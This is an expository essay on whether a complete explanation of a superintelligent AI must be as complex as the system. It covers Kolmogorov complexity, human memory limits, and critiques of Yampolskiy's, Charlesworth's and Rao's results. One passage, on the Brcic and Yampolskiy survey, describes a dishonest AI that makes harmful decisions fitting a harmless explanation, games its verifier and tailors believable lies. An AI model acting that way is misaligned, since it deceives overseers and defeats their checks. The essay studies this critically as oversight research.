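# Must an explanation of a superintelligent system be as complex as the system? Arguments from description length and human limits

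## Description length and what a person can take in

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that people will never be able to exactly explain a superintelligent system, an AI that far exceeds the best people in most intellectual work. They reason that an exact explanation would have to contain as much information as the system itself, which is more than a human mind can hold.

The argument matters because of how developers build AI systems. The leading ones are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well on its examples, which leaves the engineers with a working program that they cannot read. Researchers in explainable AI look for ways to explain what such programs do, and public bodies in the United States and the European Union have stressed that they want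 such explanations. If the argument is right, some of what they want is impossible, whatever methods anyone invents.

Rao (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that the minimum complexity of a perfect explanation is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model it explains. Most versions of the argument rely on Kolmogorov complexity at some point.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s (Grünwald and Vitányi, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2008).

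The string "01" repeated a million times is two million bits long, but *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives a program for it of about sixty characters, or some 500 bits, which uses a loop to append "01" a million times. Anyone who reads the loop knows the whole string. Any string x can also be produced by a print command followed by x itself, so K(x) can exceed the length of x only slightly. If the two million bits instead come from tossing a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then almost certainly no program is noticeably shorter than the print command and the string.

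Many strings compress only partly. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the record of the tosses compresses to a little under half its length. Other strings look random but have short descriptions. A short program can print the digits of pi indefinitely, so that program and the number n are enough to describe the first n digits.

The near certainty about the fair coin comes from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 7 that is under 1%, as Shen (2015) works out in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*; for k = 20 it is under one in a million. Shen asks his readers why they should not buy a compression program whose maker promises to shrink every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size. No program can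 do this, because there are fewer short files than long ones, and two different originals would have to share one compressed version.

This argument concerns strings picked at random, but the weights of a working network come from training, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them to fit regularities in the data. We therefore can't infer how compressible any particular network is from the fact that most strings are incompressible, and a quick version of the claim that relies on this inference has a gap.

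The choice of programming language makes little difference for large objects. By the invariance theorem, K(x) in one general-purpose language differs from K(x) in another by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. For small objects this constant can be larger than K(x) itself, so saying that an object has a complexity of 5,000 bits means little unless one also specifies the language.

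The definition extends to an AI system, which is a function from inputs to outputs. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it on every input. This gives "as complex as the system" an exact meaning and makes one part of the claim almost trivial. An explanation is complete, in the sense used here, if one can work out from it exactly what the system would do on every input. A complete explanation written formally enough for a machine to apply is itself a program for the system's function, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest such program, up to the additive constant.

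The length of that shortest program is hard to determine. The weights file and the code that runs it together form a complete explanation, so the complexity is at most their combined size. The code and data that produced the weights are another complete explanation, and in some cases a far shorter one.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is incompressible

A defender of the claim would want to show that some particular system's weights file has no much shorter equivalent, but compression software cannot show this. Gzip, for example, finds some regularities and misses others (it cannot usefully compress the digits of pi), so the size of its output is only an upper estimate of the file's complexity. In theory, one can improve the estimate by running all short programs for longer and longer and noting which of them print the file. The estimate then falls towards the true value, but, as Grünwald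 and Vitányi point out, there is no general way to tell whether it is close.

Chaitin discovered that mathematical proof has a limit too. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a computer could list all the theorems. If those theorems are true, there is a number c such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any x and any n above c.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the theory did prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. Then a program could search the theorems until it found one of the form "K(x) > n" and print that x. The program would consist of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down (thirty bits are enough for a billion). For large n, the whole program would therefore be far shorter than n bits, yet it would print a string that, according to a true theorem, no program that short can print. So the theory cannot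 prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. Shen describes the argument as a formal version of the Berry paradox, in which a twelve-word phrase picks out the smallest number that no twelve-word phrase can define.

The bound is roughly the complexity of the theory itself. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin (1995) showed that, for his own version of the programming language Lisp, a theory of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has complexity above N + 4,696 bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) supposes for illustration that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has complexity 5,000. Nearly all 6,000-bit strings would then have complexity above 5,000, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. Shen gives a higher rough ceiling for the usual theories, about 100,000 bits. In his example, the record of a million coin tosses almost surely has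 complexity above 100,000 bits, but neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove it.

A language model with 7 billion weights, each rounded to 8 bits, takes up 56 billion bits. Chaitin's proof applies to functions as well as strings, because the search program can run the weights file it finds instead of printing it. By Shen's estimate, ordinary mathematics therefore cannot prove that this model needs a description longer than about 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Stronger axioms would raise that limit only by about as much information as they contain. So although anyone who finds a short description can show it, people who believe that none exists can point only to failed searches and general plausibility.

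K(x) ignores running time, which limits what this means in practice. A short program that needs a thousand years to finish still counts as short. If only programs that stop within a fixed number of steps are allowed, a computer could in principle find the shortest by trying them all, though the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit. A person who wants an explanation also cares how long it takes to work through. Someone who has a program for pi doesn't know the 70,000th digit until the program is run.

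### What counts as an explanation

Everything so far concerns lossless descriptions, which let us recover the original bit for bit. A zip file is lossless. A compressed photograph is usually lossy, dropping detail that few viewers would miss. For random data, a lossy description can be far shorter than a lossless one. "A fair coin, tossed two million times" does not reproduce the record of the tosses, but it contains everything a gambler could use.

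Grünwald and Vitányi describe Kolmogorov's way of making this exact. It splits the description of an object into a structural part, which states a model, and a random part, which lists whatever the model leaves open. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the structural part is little more than the bias, and the random part takes up nearly all the bits. So a string can have high complexity even though the part worth knowing is tiny. We can't tell from a neural network's total complexity alone how much of it is structural and how much is random.

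A partial explanation is shorter than a complete one and leaves out or gets wrong some of the system's behaviour. Its fidelity is how closely its predictions match what the system does. Rao distinguishes the average error over inputs that occur in practice from the worst error over all possible inputs. A complete explanation must have a worst-case error of zero. Suppose an account of a spam filter correctly predicts the filter's verdict on 999 messages in a thousand. Its average error is small, but it may be completely wrong about the remaining message. That is good enough for someone deciding whether to install the filter, but much less reassuring to an inspector looking for rare, deliberate misbehaviour.

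Explanations also differ in scope: a global explanation covers all inputs, while a local one covers a single input or its surroundings. The reason a bank's system refused one applicant may fit in a line ("the debts exceeded half the income") even if the rule for all applicants runs to thousands of pages. Rao shows that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate in their own region. Suzuki and Wang add that a global explanation already yields the local one for any given input, so it cannot be shorter than a minimal local one by more than a constant. A proof that local explanations must be long would therefore apply to global ones too, but short local explanations may exist even if global ones must be long.

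An explanation can cover a system's behaviour or its weights. Rao defines an AI system purely as a function and sets its implementation aside. Many different weights files compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer and moving their connections with them changes the file but leaves every output the same. Because the weights determine the behaviour, an exact description of the weights needs at least as many bits as one of the behaviour, up to a constant.

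A model's file size is a poor guide to its description length or to how much of it a person can take in. The same 7 billion weights take 112 billion bits at 16 bits each, 56 billion at 8 and 28 billion at 4. Rounding the weights to fewer bits is lossy compression, which engineers accept when the outputs change only slightly.

Explaining a system's behaviour alone is sometimes not enough. An auditor, for example, may want to know how the system's internal states led to its answer. Suzuki and Wang handle this case by appending the numerical values of those states to the output and treating the longer output as the thing to explain. Their inequality, which links performance to explanation length, then applies without modification.

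### Memory and reading speed

The other half of the claim is about how much a person can take in. The best-known figure for human memory comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), which noted that people can repeat about seven decimal digits after hearing them once. At 3.3 bits per digit, that is about 23 bits. If immediate memory had a fixed capacity in bits, people should manage only two or three random words, at about 10 bits each, but 23 binary digits, at one bit each. In the experiments Miller reviewed, they managed about five words and about nine binary digits. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, the familiar units into which a person groups the material, almost regardless of how many bits each chunk contains.

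Chunks can grow with practice. Miller reports that the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits, calling 101 "5", for example. Smith learned to repeat a string of about 40 binary digits, while his untrained subjects managed nine.

Later work has mostly lowered the number of chunks. Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of experiments in 2001 and put the typical limit at about four, and his later article *The Magical Mystery Four* gives three to five meaningful items for young adults. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, describe a continuing dispute in which several laboratories report six or seven. Some of the disagreement comes from chunking that experimenters failed to prevent. *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression* gives the example of 1984527, which looks like seven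 items but a person can hold as four: the year 1984, then 5, 2 and 7. According to *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, half a century of experiments has found that people's accuracy with a sequence depends on how far it compresses. People exploit regularities much as a compression program does, which gives some empirical support for using description length as a stand-in for mental effort.

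A chunk can hold any number of bits, but it works only for someone who has already learned it, so chunking doesn't let people escape the limit altogether. Conditional complexity captures this dependence on prior knowledge. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Shen introduces it with the example of sending a file to a friend who already has a similar one. Knowing y can shorten the message by at most about the complexity of y, plus a small logarithmic term. Expertise therefore moves bits from the message into long-term memory, and the expert has to learn them beforehand. For the claim about superintelligent systems, how much a person can learn, and how fast, matters more than the four or seven chunks that immediate memory can hold.

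Suzuki and Wang give figures for reading speed and memory in an appendix. For speed they use 238 words a minute, the average for silent reading of English non-fiction. That average comes from Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), which covered 190 studies with 18,573 participants. At 4.6 characters a word and 7 bits a character, someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits of raw text in a year. For memory they use the record for reciting pi, 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits.

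By comparison, the file of the 7-billion-weight model, which Suzuki and Wang call extremely small by the standards of 2026, is 56 billion bits long. Reading it would take about 14 years without a break, or 42 years at eight hours a day. It is 240,000 times as long as the memorised stretch of pi. Suzuki and Wang need only the order of magnitude, because they treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

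Even 14 years is an underestimate, because it is based on raw characters. These overstate the information in English, since much of a text is predictable from what came before. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries about 1 bit per letter, compared with the 4.8 bits that an alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry. Later work with language models confirmed his estimate. At that rate, a year of unbroken reading delivers around 0.6 billion bits. If the 56 billion bits were incompressible and someone rewrote them as ordinary prose, reading the result would take roughly a century.

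The 56 billion bits are also a raw count, and the model may contain much less information. A book of 100,000 words, which takes about seven hours to read, carries roughly half a million bits. For such a book to explain the model completely, the file would have to compress by a factor of more than 100,000, which seems very unlikely. But half a million bits is above Shen's ceiling on what the usual theories can prove, so ordinary mathematics cannot show that no such book exists.

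## Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligent decisions cannot be explained

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied this kind of reasoning to the individual decisions of an AI system. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out two impossibility results. Unexplainability means that nobody can explain certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

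Taken literally, the two definitions are equivalent, because saying that no accurate explanation is comprehensible is the same as saying that every accurate explanation is incomprehensible. Yampolskiy supports them with different arguments, basing unexplainability on the amount of information behind a decision and incomprehensibility on the limits of the human mind.

Both definitions also refer only to "certain decisions", so a single inexplicable decision would make them true. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he writes that "a whole spectrum of AIs can be developed", from completely explainable to completely unexplainable. He places superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted domains at the unexplainable end. The definitions do not specify what share of such a system's decisions cannot be explained, which an inspector would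 want to know.

### The loan model

Yampolskiy starts from a dilemma about explaining a large neural network's decision, which may depend on billions of weighted factors. Simplifying the explanation makes it less accurate, but including every factor amounts to handing over a copy of the network, from which the listener learns nothing.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage lender whose network uses a hundred features of each applicant to approve or refuse a loan. A list of all hundred features and their weights would be of little use to the applicant, so the system gives only the one or two most important. He considers this explanation inaccurate because the other features also contributed, and a decision based on the top one or two alone might have gone the other way.

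Whether the other 98 features could have changed the decision depends on the applicant. Suppose the lender's program adds up points for the hundred features and approves anyone whose total is above zero. One applicant loses 60 points for her debts and missed payments, and the other 98 features can add at most 50. The lender can accurately tell her that these two facts decided the outcome, because nothing else in her file could have raised her total above zero. Another applicant loses only 30 points on his two worst features, so the same kind of explanation would be wrong for him. Some of a system's decisions can therefore have short, accurate explanations while others don't. The same distinction applies to a neural network, but its features interact, so it is harder to establish that two of them were enough.

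The example also shows that length is only part of the problem. A network with a hundred inputs and one layer of fifty neurons has about 5,100 weights. At 8 bits each, they total about 41,000 bits, less than a tenth of the information in a 100,000-word book. A person could read them all and still not know why the lender refused the loan. Yampolskiy attributes this to "semantic complexity" and abstract representation as well as size, which seems right, but his attempted proof deals only with size.

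### The step to lossless compression

Yampolskiy's proof starts from the premise that an AI's decisions follow from its input and its model. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision, which Yampolskiy treats as a problem of lossless compression. The input and the model can be written together as a single integer. By the counting argument, some integers have no shorter description, so some decisions have no explanation that is both simpler and complete.

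This short version of the claim has the same gap, because the counting argument applies to integers picked at random, and training does not pick a model at random.

Including the input in the encoding causes a further problem. Suppose a program reads a file that records a million coin tosses as 1s and 0s, and reports that the number of 1s is even. One sentence explains this result: the program counted the 1s and got an even number. The explanation doesn't need to reproduce the file, because the person who asks already has it. But the integer that encodes the file and the program together is almost certainly incompressible, so by Yampolskiy's reasoning nobody should be able to explain the result.

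If we leave out the input, only the complexity of the model remains. Some models surely are too complex for a short description, and a very capable one may well be among them. Yampolskiy set out to prove that it is, but the counting argument doesn't prove this. Chaitin's limit on proofs of complexity also means that nobody could prove that a particular large model has no short description.

Yampolskiy reduces explanation to compression, although his own literature review quotes a reason for caution. The computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed a separate measure of how hard a string is to comprehend, on the grounds that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information "but not the complexity to understand them".

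One way to avoid this problem would be to build an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy answers that such an AI would not make the best decision for the problem at hand, that this could be unsafe, and that people should therefore discourage it. His answer assumes that the best decision cannot be explained, but often it may be explainable. He himself describes a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. And where several options are about equally good, choosing the one with a short explanation makes the decision hardly any worse.

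How much is lost in other cases is an open question, which Suzuki and Wang's inequality addresses. Yampolskiy cites evidence of tendencies, quoting a 2018 survey in which Adadi and Berrada write that there is "often a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability" and that the most accurate models "usually are not very explainable".

Yampolskiy warns that engineers need accurate explanations to learn from AI failures, and that people who get used to accepting answers without explanation will not notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative. If so, choosing a slightly worse decision that people can check may be safer than relying on the best decision when they can't check it.

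### What "100% accurate" requires

Yampolskiy's argument depends heavily on the phrase "100% accurate", which he does not define. He later acknowledged this in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility theorems that he wrote with Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the 2019 definitions do not specify what accuracy should be measured against, and define understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof. They propose their own standard, under which the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that led to it, or an equivalent.

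By this standard, many everyday programs are unexplainable too. A good program makes about 20 million comparisons to sort a million names alphabetically, and nobody could follow the full record of them. Yet students can learn the method in an afternoon, and anyone with the method and the list of names can reconstruct every comparison. Unless the method counts as an equivalent of the full record, alphabetical sorting is as inexplicable as anything a superintelligence might do. If it does count, even a very long computation can have a short and perfectly accurate explanation. Whether a neural network can be explained this way then depends on whether its weights have a short equivalent, which the compression argument did not settle.

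Most people who ask for an explanation want less than this. The loan applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, and a regulator may want to know whether the lender's system uses race. An answer to either question can be entirely correct without reproducing the computation. The chess program's explanation likewise shows that the sacrifice was right but leaves out how the program found it.

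Yampolskiy concludes that explanations become less comprehensible as they become more accurate, and that nothing non-trivial can be both accurate and understandable. Rao later proved a precise version of the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Yampolskiy dismisses the middle ground in one sentence: "There is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it." That is true in some settings. For example, someone who almost understands a reactor's shutdown procedure may be more dangerous than someone who knows they don't understand it at all.

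But even writers who share much of Yampolskiy's pessimism can hold that understanding comes in degrees. Rakover (2022), in *How Can Behavior Be Understood if Its Explanation is Not Comprehended?*, argues that an explanation nobody understands explains nothing, because it needs a second explanation, which may need a third, and so on. He thinks today's most successful AI models of human behaviour are explanations of this kind. Yet he also distinguishes a low level of understanding, knowing which parts of a network go with which output, from a high level, knowing the detailed mechanism that leads from input to output. He restricts his argument to current models and says he has no idea whether understandable ones will follow.

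### Minds with more states than ours

For the human half of his case, Yampolskiy draws on his earlier work on the space of possible minds. Each mind design corresponds to an integer, so every mind is finite. But there are infinitely many designs, and some have far more states than others. Since a human mind has only finitely many states, he concludes from the pigeonhole principle that there are minds which no human mind can ever fully understand. (The principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole.)

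The principle shows that a small mind cannot have a separate state for every state of a larger one, but people seldom understand things that way. The air in a living room contains roughly ten times as many molecules as a human brain has atoms, yet a short formula gives its pressure from the volume, temperature and amount of gas. This reply succeeds only in part, because the formula is a lossy description. It works because the differences between individual molecules average out. Yampolskiy could answer that the parts of a mind don't average out in the same way, and that a similar description of an AI would drop the details we would care about.

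Computers provide a better counterexample. A 300-bit electronic counter has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but "add one at every tick" describes its behaviour exactly. By common estimates, an exabyte data centre stores thousands of times as many bits as a brain has synapses, and its engineers can still explain how it will store and retrieve any file. So a system with more states does not necessarily need a longer explanation, even a complete one.

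One can repair the argument by counting descriptions instead of states. Only finitely many programs are short enough for a person to take in, but programs can compute infinitely many functions. Some possible minds therefore have no complete explanation that a person could take in. Counting does not show whether the superintelligent systems that someone might build are among them.

Yampolskiy also argues from a gap in intelligence. Universities test applicants because some courses require a certain level of ability, and parents tell a five-year-old about a seed and an egg instead of DNA. He expects a similar or larger gap between a superintelligence and human adults. In earlier work, he proposed measuring an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. From this he predicts a barrier to human understanding at any concept that would require an IQ above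 250, since no person has ever tested that high. He adds that the barrier may be much lower in practice.

An IQ of 250 means very little. IQ tests rank people against one another, usually with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, which only about one person in 10²³ would reach under a normal distribution. So nobody among eight billion people would reach it, even if human understanding had no limits. Nobody has worked out how to measure the IQ that a concept requires, either.

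The comparison with children is harder to dismiss. An adult has more knowledge and more mental capacity than a five-year-old, and teaching can supply only the knowledge. A superintelligence might exceed us in both. Yampolskiy's examples do not separate the two, so they do not show how much of the gap would remain after years of study.

### Paper, computers and colleagues

Memory is Yampolskiy's most concrete example of missing capacity. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and he imagines a machine that holds a trillion, which would seem infinite to an unaided person. He compares this difference to the one between weaker and stronger automata, which are idealised computing machines. A finite automaton has fixed memory, so it cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of unlimited length, which may have more open brackets than it can track. A machine with an unlimited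 stack can do this because it has room to record them all. Similarly, he argues, people will in practice fail to comprehend some explanations that a superintelligent system produces.

Yampolskiy grants that in theory, given infinite time, people and superintelligent machines belong to the same class. They also belong to the same class in practice, because any machine that someone could build has finite memory and so, strictly speaking, is a finite automaton too, only a much larger one. A finite automaton moves into a stronger class when it gets extra memory to write on, and people have had that since they invented writing. Alan Turing modelled his abstract computing machine of 1936 on a person writing symbols on squared paper. Besides, explaining an automaton is a different task from doing its work. Someone can understand the bracket checker from a two-sentence description and still lose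 count at the thirtieth open bracket.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue more generally that such aids matter. They reply to philosophers such as Colin McGinn, who hold that evolution left some parts of the world permanently beyond human understanding, much as prime numbers are beyond dogs. Boudry and colleagues object that this view considers only the unaided brain. Scientists could not model the Earth's climate unaided, but they do it routinely with mathematics and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community as a whole does. If there is a limit, they expect science to slow gradually as costs rise, without ever stopping completely. They challenge anyone who claims that a problem is insoluble to show that no combination of aids would bring us closer to solving it.

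Some of these aids help more than others with an AI system. Chunking stretches short-term memory, but only for material a person has already learned. Written records help more. Anyone with a pencil can multiply two 100-digit numbers while holding only a few digits in mind at a time, so the seven-item limit alone rules out very little. *The end of science* (Riegler, 1998) makes the same point about computers, which let scientists carry out long deductions outside their own heads. But paper does not save reading time, and one person would still need 14 years without a break to read the file of the 7-billion-weight model.

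A team of a thousand people could read the file in about five days, but each of them would know only a thousandth of the weights, which explains nothing. Division of labour works in particle physics because the people who build the magnets can tell everyone else in a few sentences what the magnets do. A team can understand a network that no member could understand alone if its parts can be summarised in this way, but adding people won't help if every part makes sense only together with all the others. Even a system that a team understood could still be incomprehensible by Yampolskiy's definition, which refers to complete understanding by any one human. But a team's understanding would be enough for most practical purposes, such as deciding whether a system is safe to use.

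Boudry and colleagues offer only limited reassurance. They distinguish having an accurate representation of something from grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can calculate the properties of a four-dimensional cube, for example, though they probably can't picture one. A neural network's weights file is already an accurate representation of the network, so the whole difficulty lies in grasping it, and Boudry and colleagues accept that science might produce accurate theories that nobody can grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Scientific American's *Is science infinite*, suspects that human understanding may first reach its limit with very complex systems, including our own brains.

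In the 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, Yampolskiy conceded that people can do better if they write things down and use computers or narrow AI systems. He maintained that a significant difference would remain. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than impossibility, and its strength depends on how good the tools become.

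### Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem

Yampolskiy writes that known impossibility results support his case. The main one he cites is a theorem that Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, first published in 2006. The theorem deals with halting problems, which are questions of the form "does this program ever stop?" Turing proved that no program can answer all of them correctly. Many questions in mathematics can be put in this form. For instance, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem runs forever if and only if the theorem is true.

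*The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) states a theorem about any agent A, any program S that outputs verdicts on halting problems, and any "adequate" formal system F in which A must write its proofs. The theorem is that if A can correctly deduce S's correctness-related properties, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems.

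Each term has a technical meaning:

- An agent is any function from natural numbers to natural numbers. This covers people, machines and teams of both. It may make any number of mistakes on other questions.
- To deduce the correctness-related properties of S, agent A must be able to prove, for every program P, whether S gives a wrong verdict on P. Where S gives a verdict, A must also be able to prove what it is, if F contains such a proof. A must prove that every output of S is an attempt to answer the question, and must manage up to three further steps of elementary logic.
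- S lacks A's capability if there is a program for which A can prove the right answer and can also prove that S does not give it.
- F is adequate if it extends ordinary arithmetic, includes a certain set of true statements among its axioms, and proves nothing false about arithmetic. There is also a technical condition on how it encodes formulas as numbers.

The proof resembles Turing's. It uses S to construct a program S′, which runs S on the question of whether S′ itself will halt. S′ halts if S answers that it runs forever, and runs forever if S answers that it halts. If S never answers, S′ runs forever while it waits. So S either gives a wrong answer about S′ or gives none. By assumption, A can prove whether S is wrong and what it answered, so A can prove whether S′ halts.

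Description length plays no part in any of this. Take a program that answers "it halts" to every question. That one sentence is a complete explanation of the program. Yet no agent that relies on a fixed list of axioms and rules can deduce its correctness-related properties in Charlesworth's sense. The agent would have to prove, for every program in existence, whether "it halts" is the right answer, and Turing's result rules that out. (Charlesworth notes that one could greatly weaken the requirement on A.)

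The theorem implies that if a superintelligent system S correctly settles every halting problem that people can settle, then people cannot prove that S lacks their capability, so they cannot deduce its correctness-related properties. But people cannot deduce these properties for the one-line program either, so their failure to do so for a superintelligence is not evidence that it is hard to explain.

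Charlesworth's own conclusion is narrower and concerns self-knowledge. No agent can correctly deduce that it lacks its own capability, so no agent can deduce its own correctness-related properties. To conclude that no agent can fully understand itself, he needs an extra premise, which he calls Knuth's Thesis after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It holds that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He takes no position on whether the thesis is true. The 2006 version of his theorem used the word "understand", which he removed in 2014 for clarity.

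Yampolskiy thinks it reasonable to conclude that a system which does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. This doesn't follow from the theorem. A short program can print its own source code, and almost any program can log its steps, without proving anything about its own correctness. His evidence from human psychology has a similar weakness. People cannot say how they recognise faces, and in experiments, split-brain patients (whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected) invent reasons for what they have just done. These failures of introspection do not show that an outside investigator with full access to the system would also fail to explain it.

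### Later versions of the argument

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats both definitions. Yampolskiy's 2019 paper cites his companion result that people cannot precisely predict what a smarter system will do. In a 2019 post for Mind Matters, he concluded from this unpredictability that AI can never be 100% safe. He added that people can still aim for safer AI because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

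In the 2021 interview, Yampolskiy moved further towards treating explainability as a matter of degree. The host, Lucas Perry, pointed out that adults often compress a decision into a sentence a child can follow, and that such an explanation is lossy but not worthless. Yampolskiy agreed that an explanation is either lossless or lossy. Asked whether a lossy explanation differs from none at all, he said that it depends on the gap in intelligence and that the two converge in the extreme. Between near equals, leaving out the last variable may not matter, but he said that as the gap grows, the explanation leaves out a growing percentage of the decision.

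This position is more defensible than the one in the 2019 paper, but it is no longer an impossibility result, and it needs a way to measure the percentage. The share of factors that an explanation omits is a poor measure of how much of the decision it leaves unexplained. In the lender's program, for example, two features out of a hundred can completely account for a refusal.

Perry then objected that children are usually well served by adults whose reasons they only partly understand. I think this is the most important objection for anyone interested in safety. Yampolskiy replied that a person in the child's position has surrendered control. That is true of a child who has no other protection, but less clearly true of someone who receives lossy explanations and can also test the system, compare it with others or switch it off.

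In a survey published in a journal in 2023, Brcic and Yampolskiy list several dozen impossibility theorems and mark whether each has a proof. They mark Yampolskiy's own two results, unexplainability and incomprehensibility, as unproven because, they say, both equate explanations with mathematical proofs and borrow the limits on proofs, including Gödel's. They mark Charlesworth's theorem as proven, but note that it takes comprehension to mean producing proofs and playing halting games.

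The survey instead offers a new result, with a sketch of a proof. Brcic and Yampolskiy imagine a system that makes a decision, an explainer that simplifies it, and a verifier who accepts or rejects the decision based on the explanation. Many simple explanations fit the same decision, and the verifier cannot tell which is true without the full computation. A dishonest system can exploit this by making harmful decisions that also fit a harmless explanation, and it gains more if it has a better model of the verifier. The 2019 paper had already warned that an AI could tailor believable lies to the people it talks to.

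I find this more convincing than the compression argument because it relies on something common. A lender that refuses applicants because of where they live can nearly always cite something else in the file. The usual remedy is to test the explanations on new cases. "Her debts were too high" and "she lives in the wrong district" both fit one refusal, but they make different predictions about a second applicant with the same debts and a better address. Each new case rules out some explanations. This gives no certainty, because a clever enough system might anticipate the test cases. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise say in their conclusion that proofs of 100% safety are unobtainable but probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

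Brcic lists the two results again on a web page, *Impossibility theorems in AI*, and reproduces a warning there from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. Lipton thinks impossibility proofs are useful because they show where to attack a problem, but he is troubled that they often fail to establish that they cover every possible method. That criticism fits the 2019 paper, which considers only perfectly accurate explanations and treats all others as simplifications for children.

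Yampolskiy (2024), in *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, devotes a chapter to the two results. The publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, presents the book's message as a demand that nobody develop AI without proof that people can control it. This shifts the burden of proof from Yampolskiy, who tried to show in the 2019 paper that accurate explanation is impossible, to developers, who would have to show that control is possible. One can accept the demand out of caution alone, whether or not superintelligent decisions turn out to be explainable.

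## Rao's theorem that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Yampolskiy held that explanations lose accuracy as they become easier to understand, but he had no measure of either quality. Rao measures an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity and its accuracy by its average or worst-case error. The main theorem is correct and takes two lines to prove. Several further results, including one about regulation, do not hold as stated.

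### The least error for a given length

Rao treats an AI system as a function f, and an explanation as another function g that takes the same inputs and approximates f's outputs. Rao defines the interpretability class Iₖ as the set of all functions with a complexity of at most k bits, where k represents how much a person can understand. Iₖ has fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ members, because there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k bits.

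The name overstates how understandable these programs are, since a short program can be very hard to follow, as programs that play Go and chess show. Impossibility results still hold, because if nothing in Iₖ predicts a system well, then nothing understandable in Iₖ does either. But when Rao shows that a short explanation exists, people may still be unable to follow it.

Rao then defines two quantities. The least error, ε_f(k), is the smallest error with which any function in Iₖ approximates f. The least complexity, κ_f(δ), is the smallest k for which some function in Iₖ has an error of at most δ. Both describe the same falling curve on a graph of error against length, where ε_f(k) is the height at length k and κ_f(δ) is the length at which the curve falls to height δ.

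The Complexity Gap Theorem states that if an explanation g is simpler than the system f by more than a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs on at least one input. To prove it, suppose that they agree on every input. Then f and g are the same function, so any program that computes one also computes the other, and K(f) = K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The argument works without the constant if both complexities are measured in the same programming language. It would also work with any other property of a function, because two functions that differ in any property must be different functions, just as two numbers that leave different remainders when divided by seven must be different numbers. The theorem therefore guarantees at least one input on which the simpler explanation fails, but it does not show how many such inputs there are or whether anyone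 will ever enter one.

Rao also claims that every explanation simpler than f has both a worst-case error and an average error above zero. The claim about average error is false if some inputs never occur. Suppose a program looks up delivery charges by postcode and returns arbitrary numbers for strings that are not postcodes. An explanation that ignores those strings can be far simpler than the program and still have zero average error over real postcodes.

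### A rule with a million exceptions

A function that returns yes or no for each 40-bit input has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. One such function returns yes when the first bit is 1 and no when it is 0, except on a million arbitrarily scattered inputs, where it returns the opposite.

A complete explanation has to identify all the exceptions. Listing them would take 40 million bits. Their order doesn't matter, which saves about 18.5 million bits and leaves about 21.5 million, the base-2 logarithm of the number of sets of a million inputs that can be chosen from 2⁴⁰. By the counting argument, fewer than one in a million such sets has a description more than 20 bits shorter than this. Written as English prose, at one bit per letter, the description would fill about forty books of 100,000 words.

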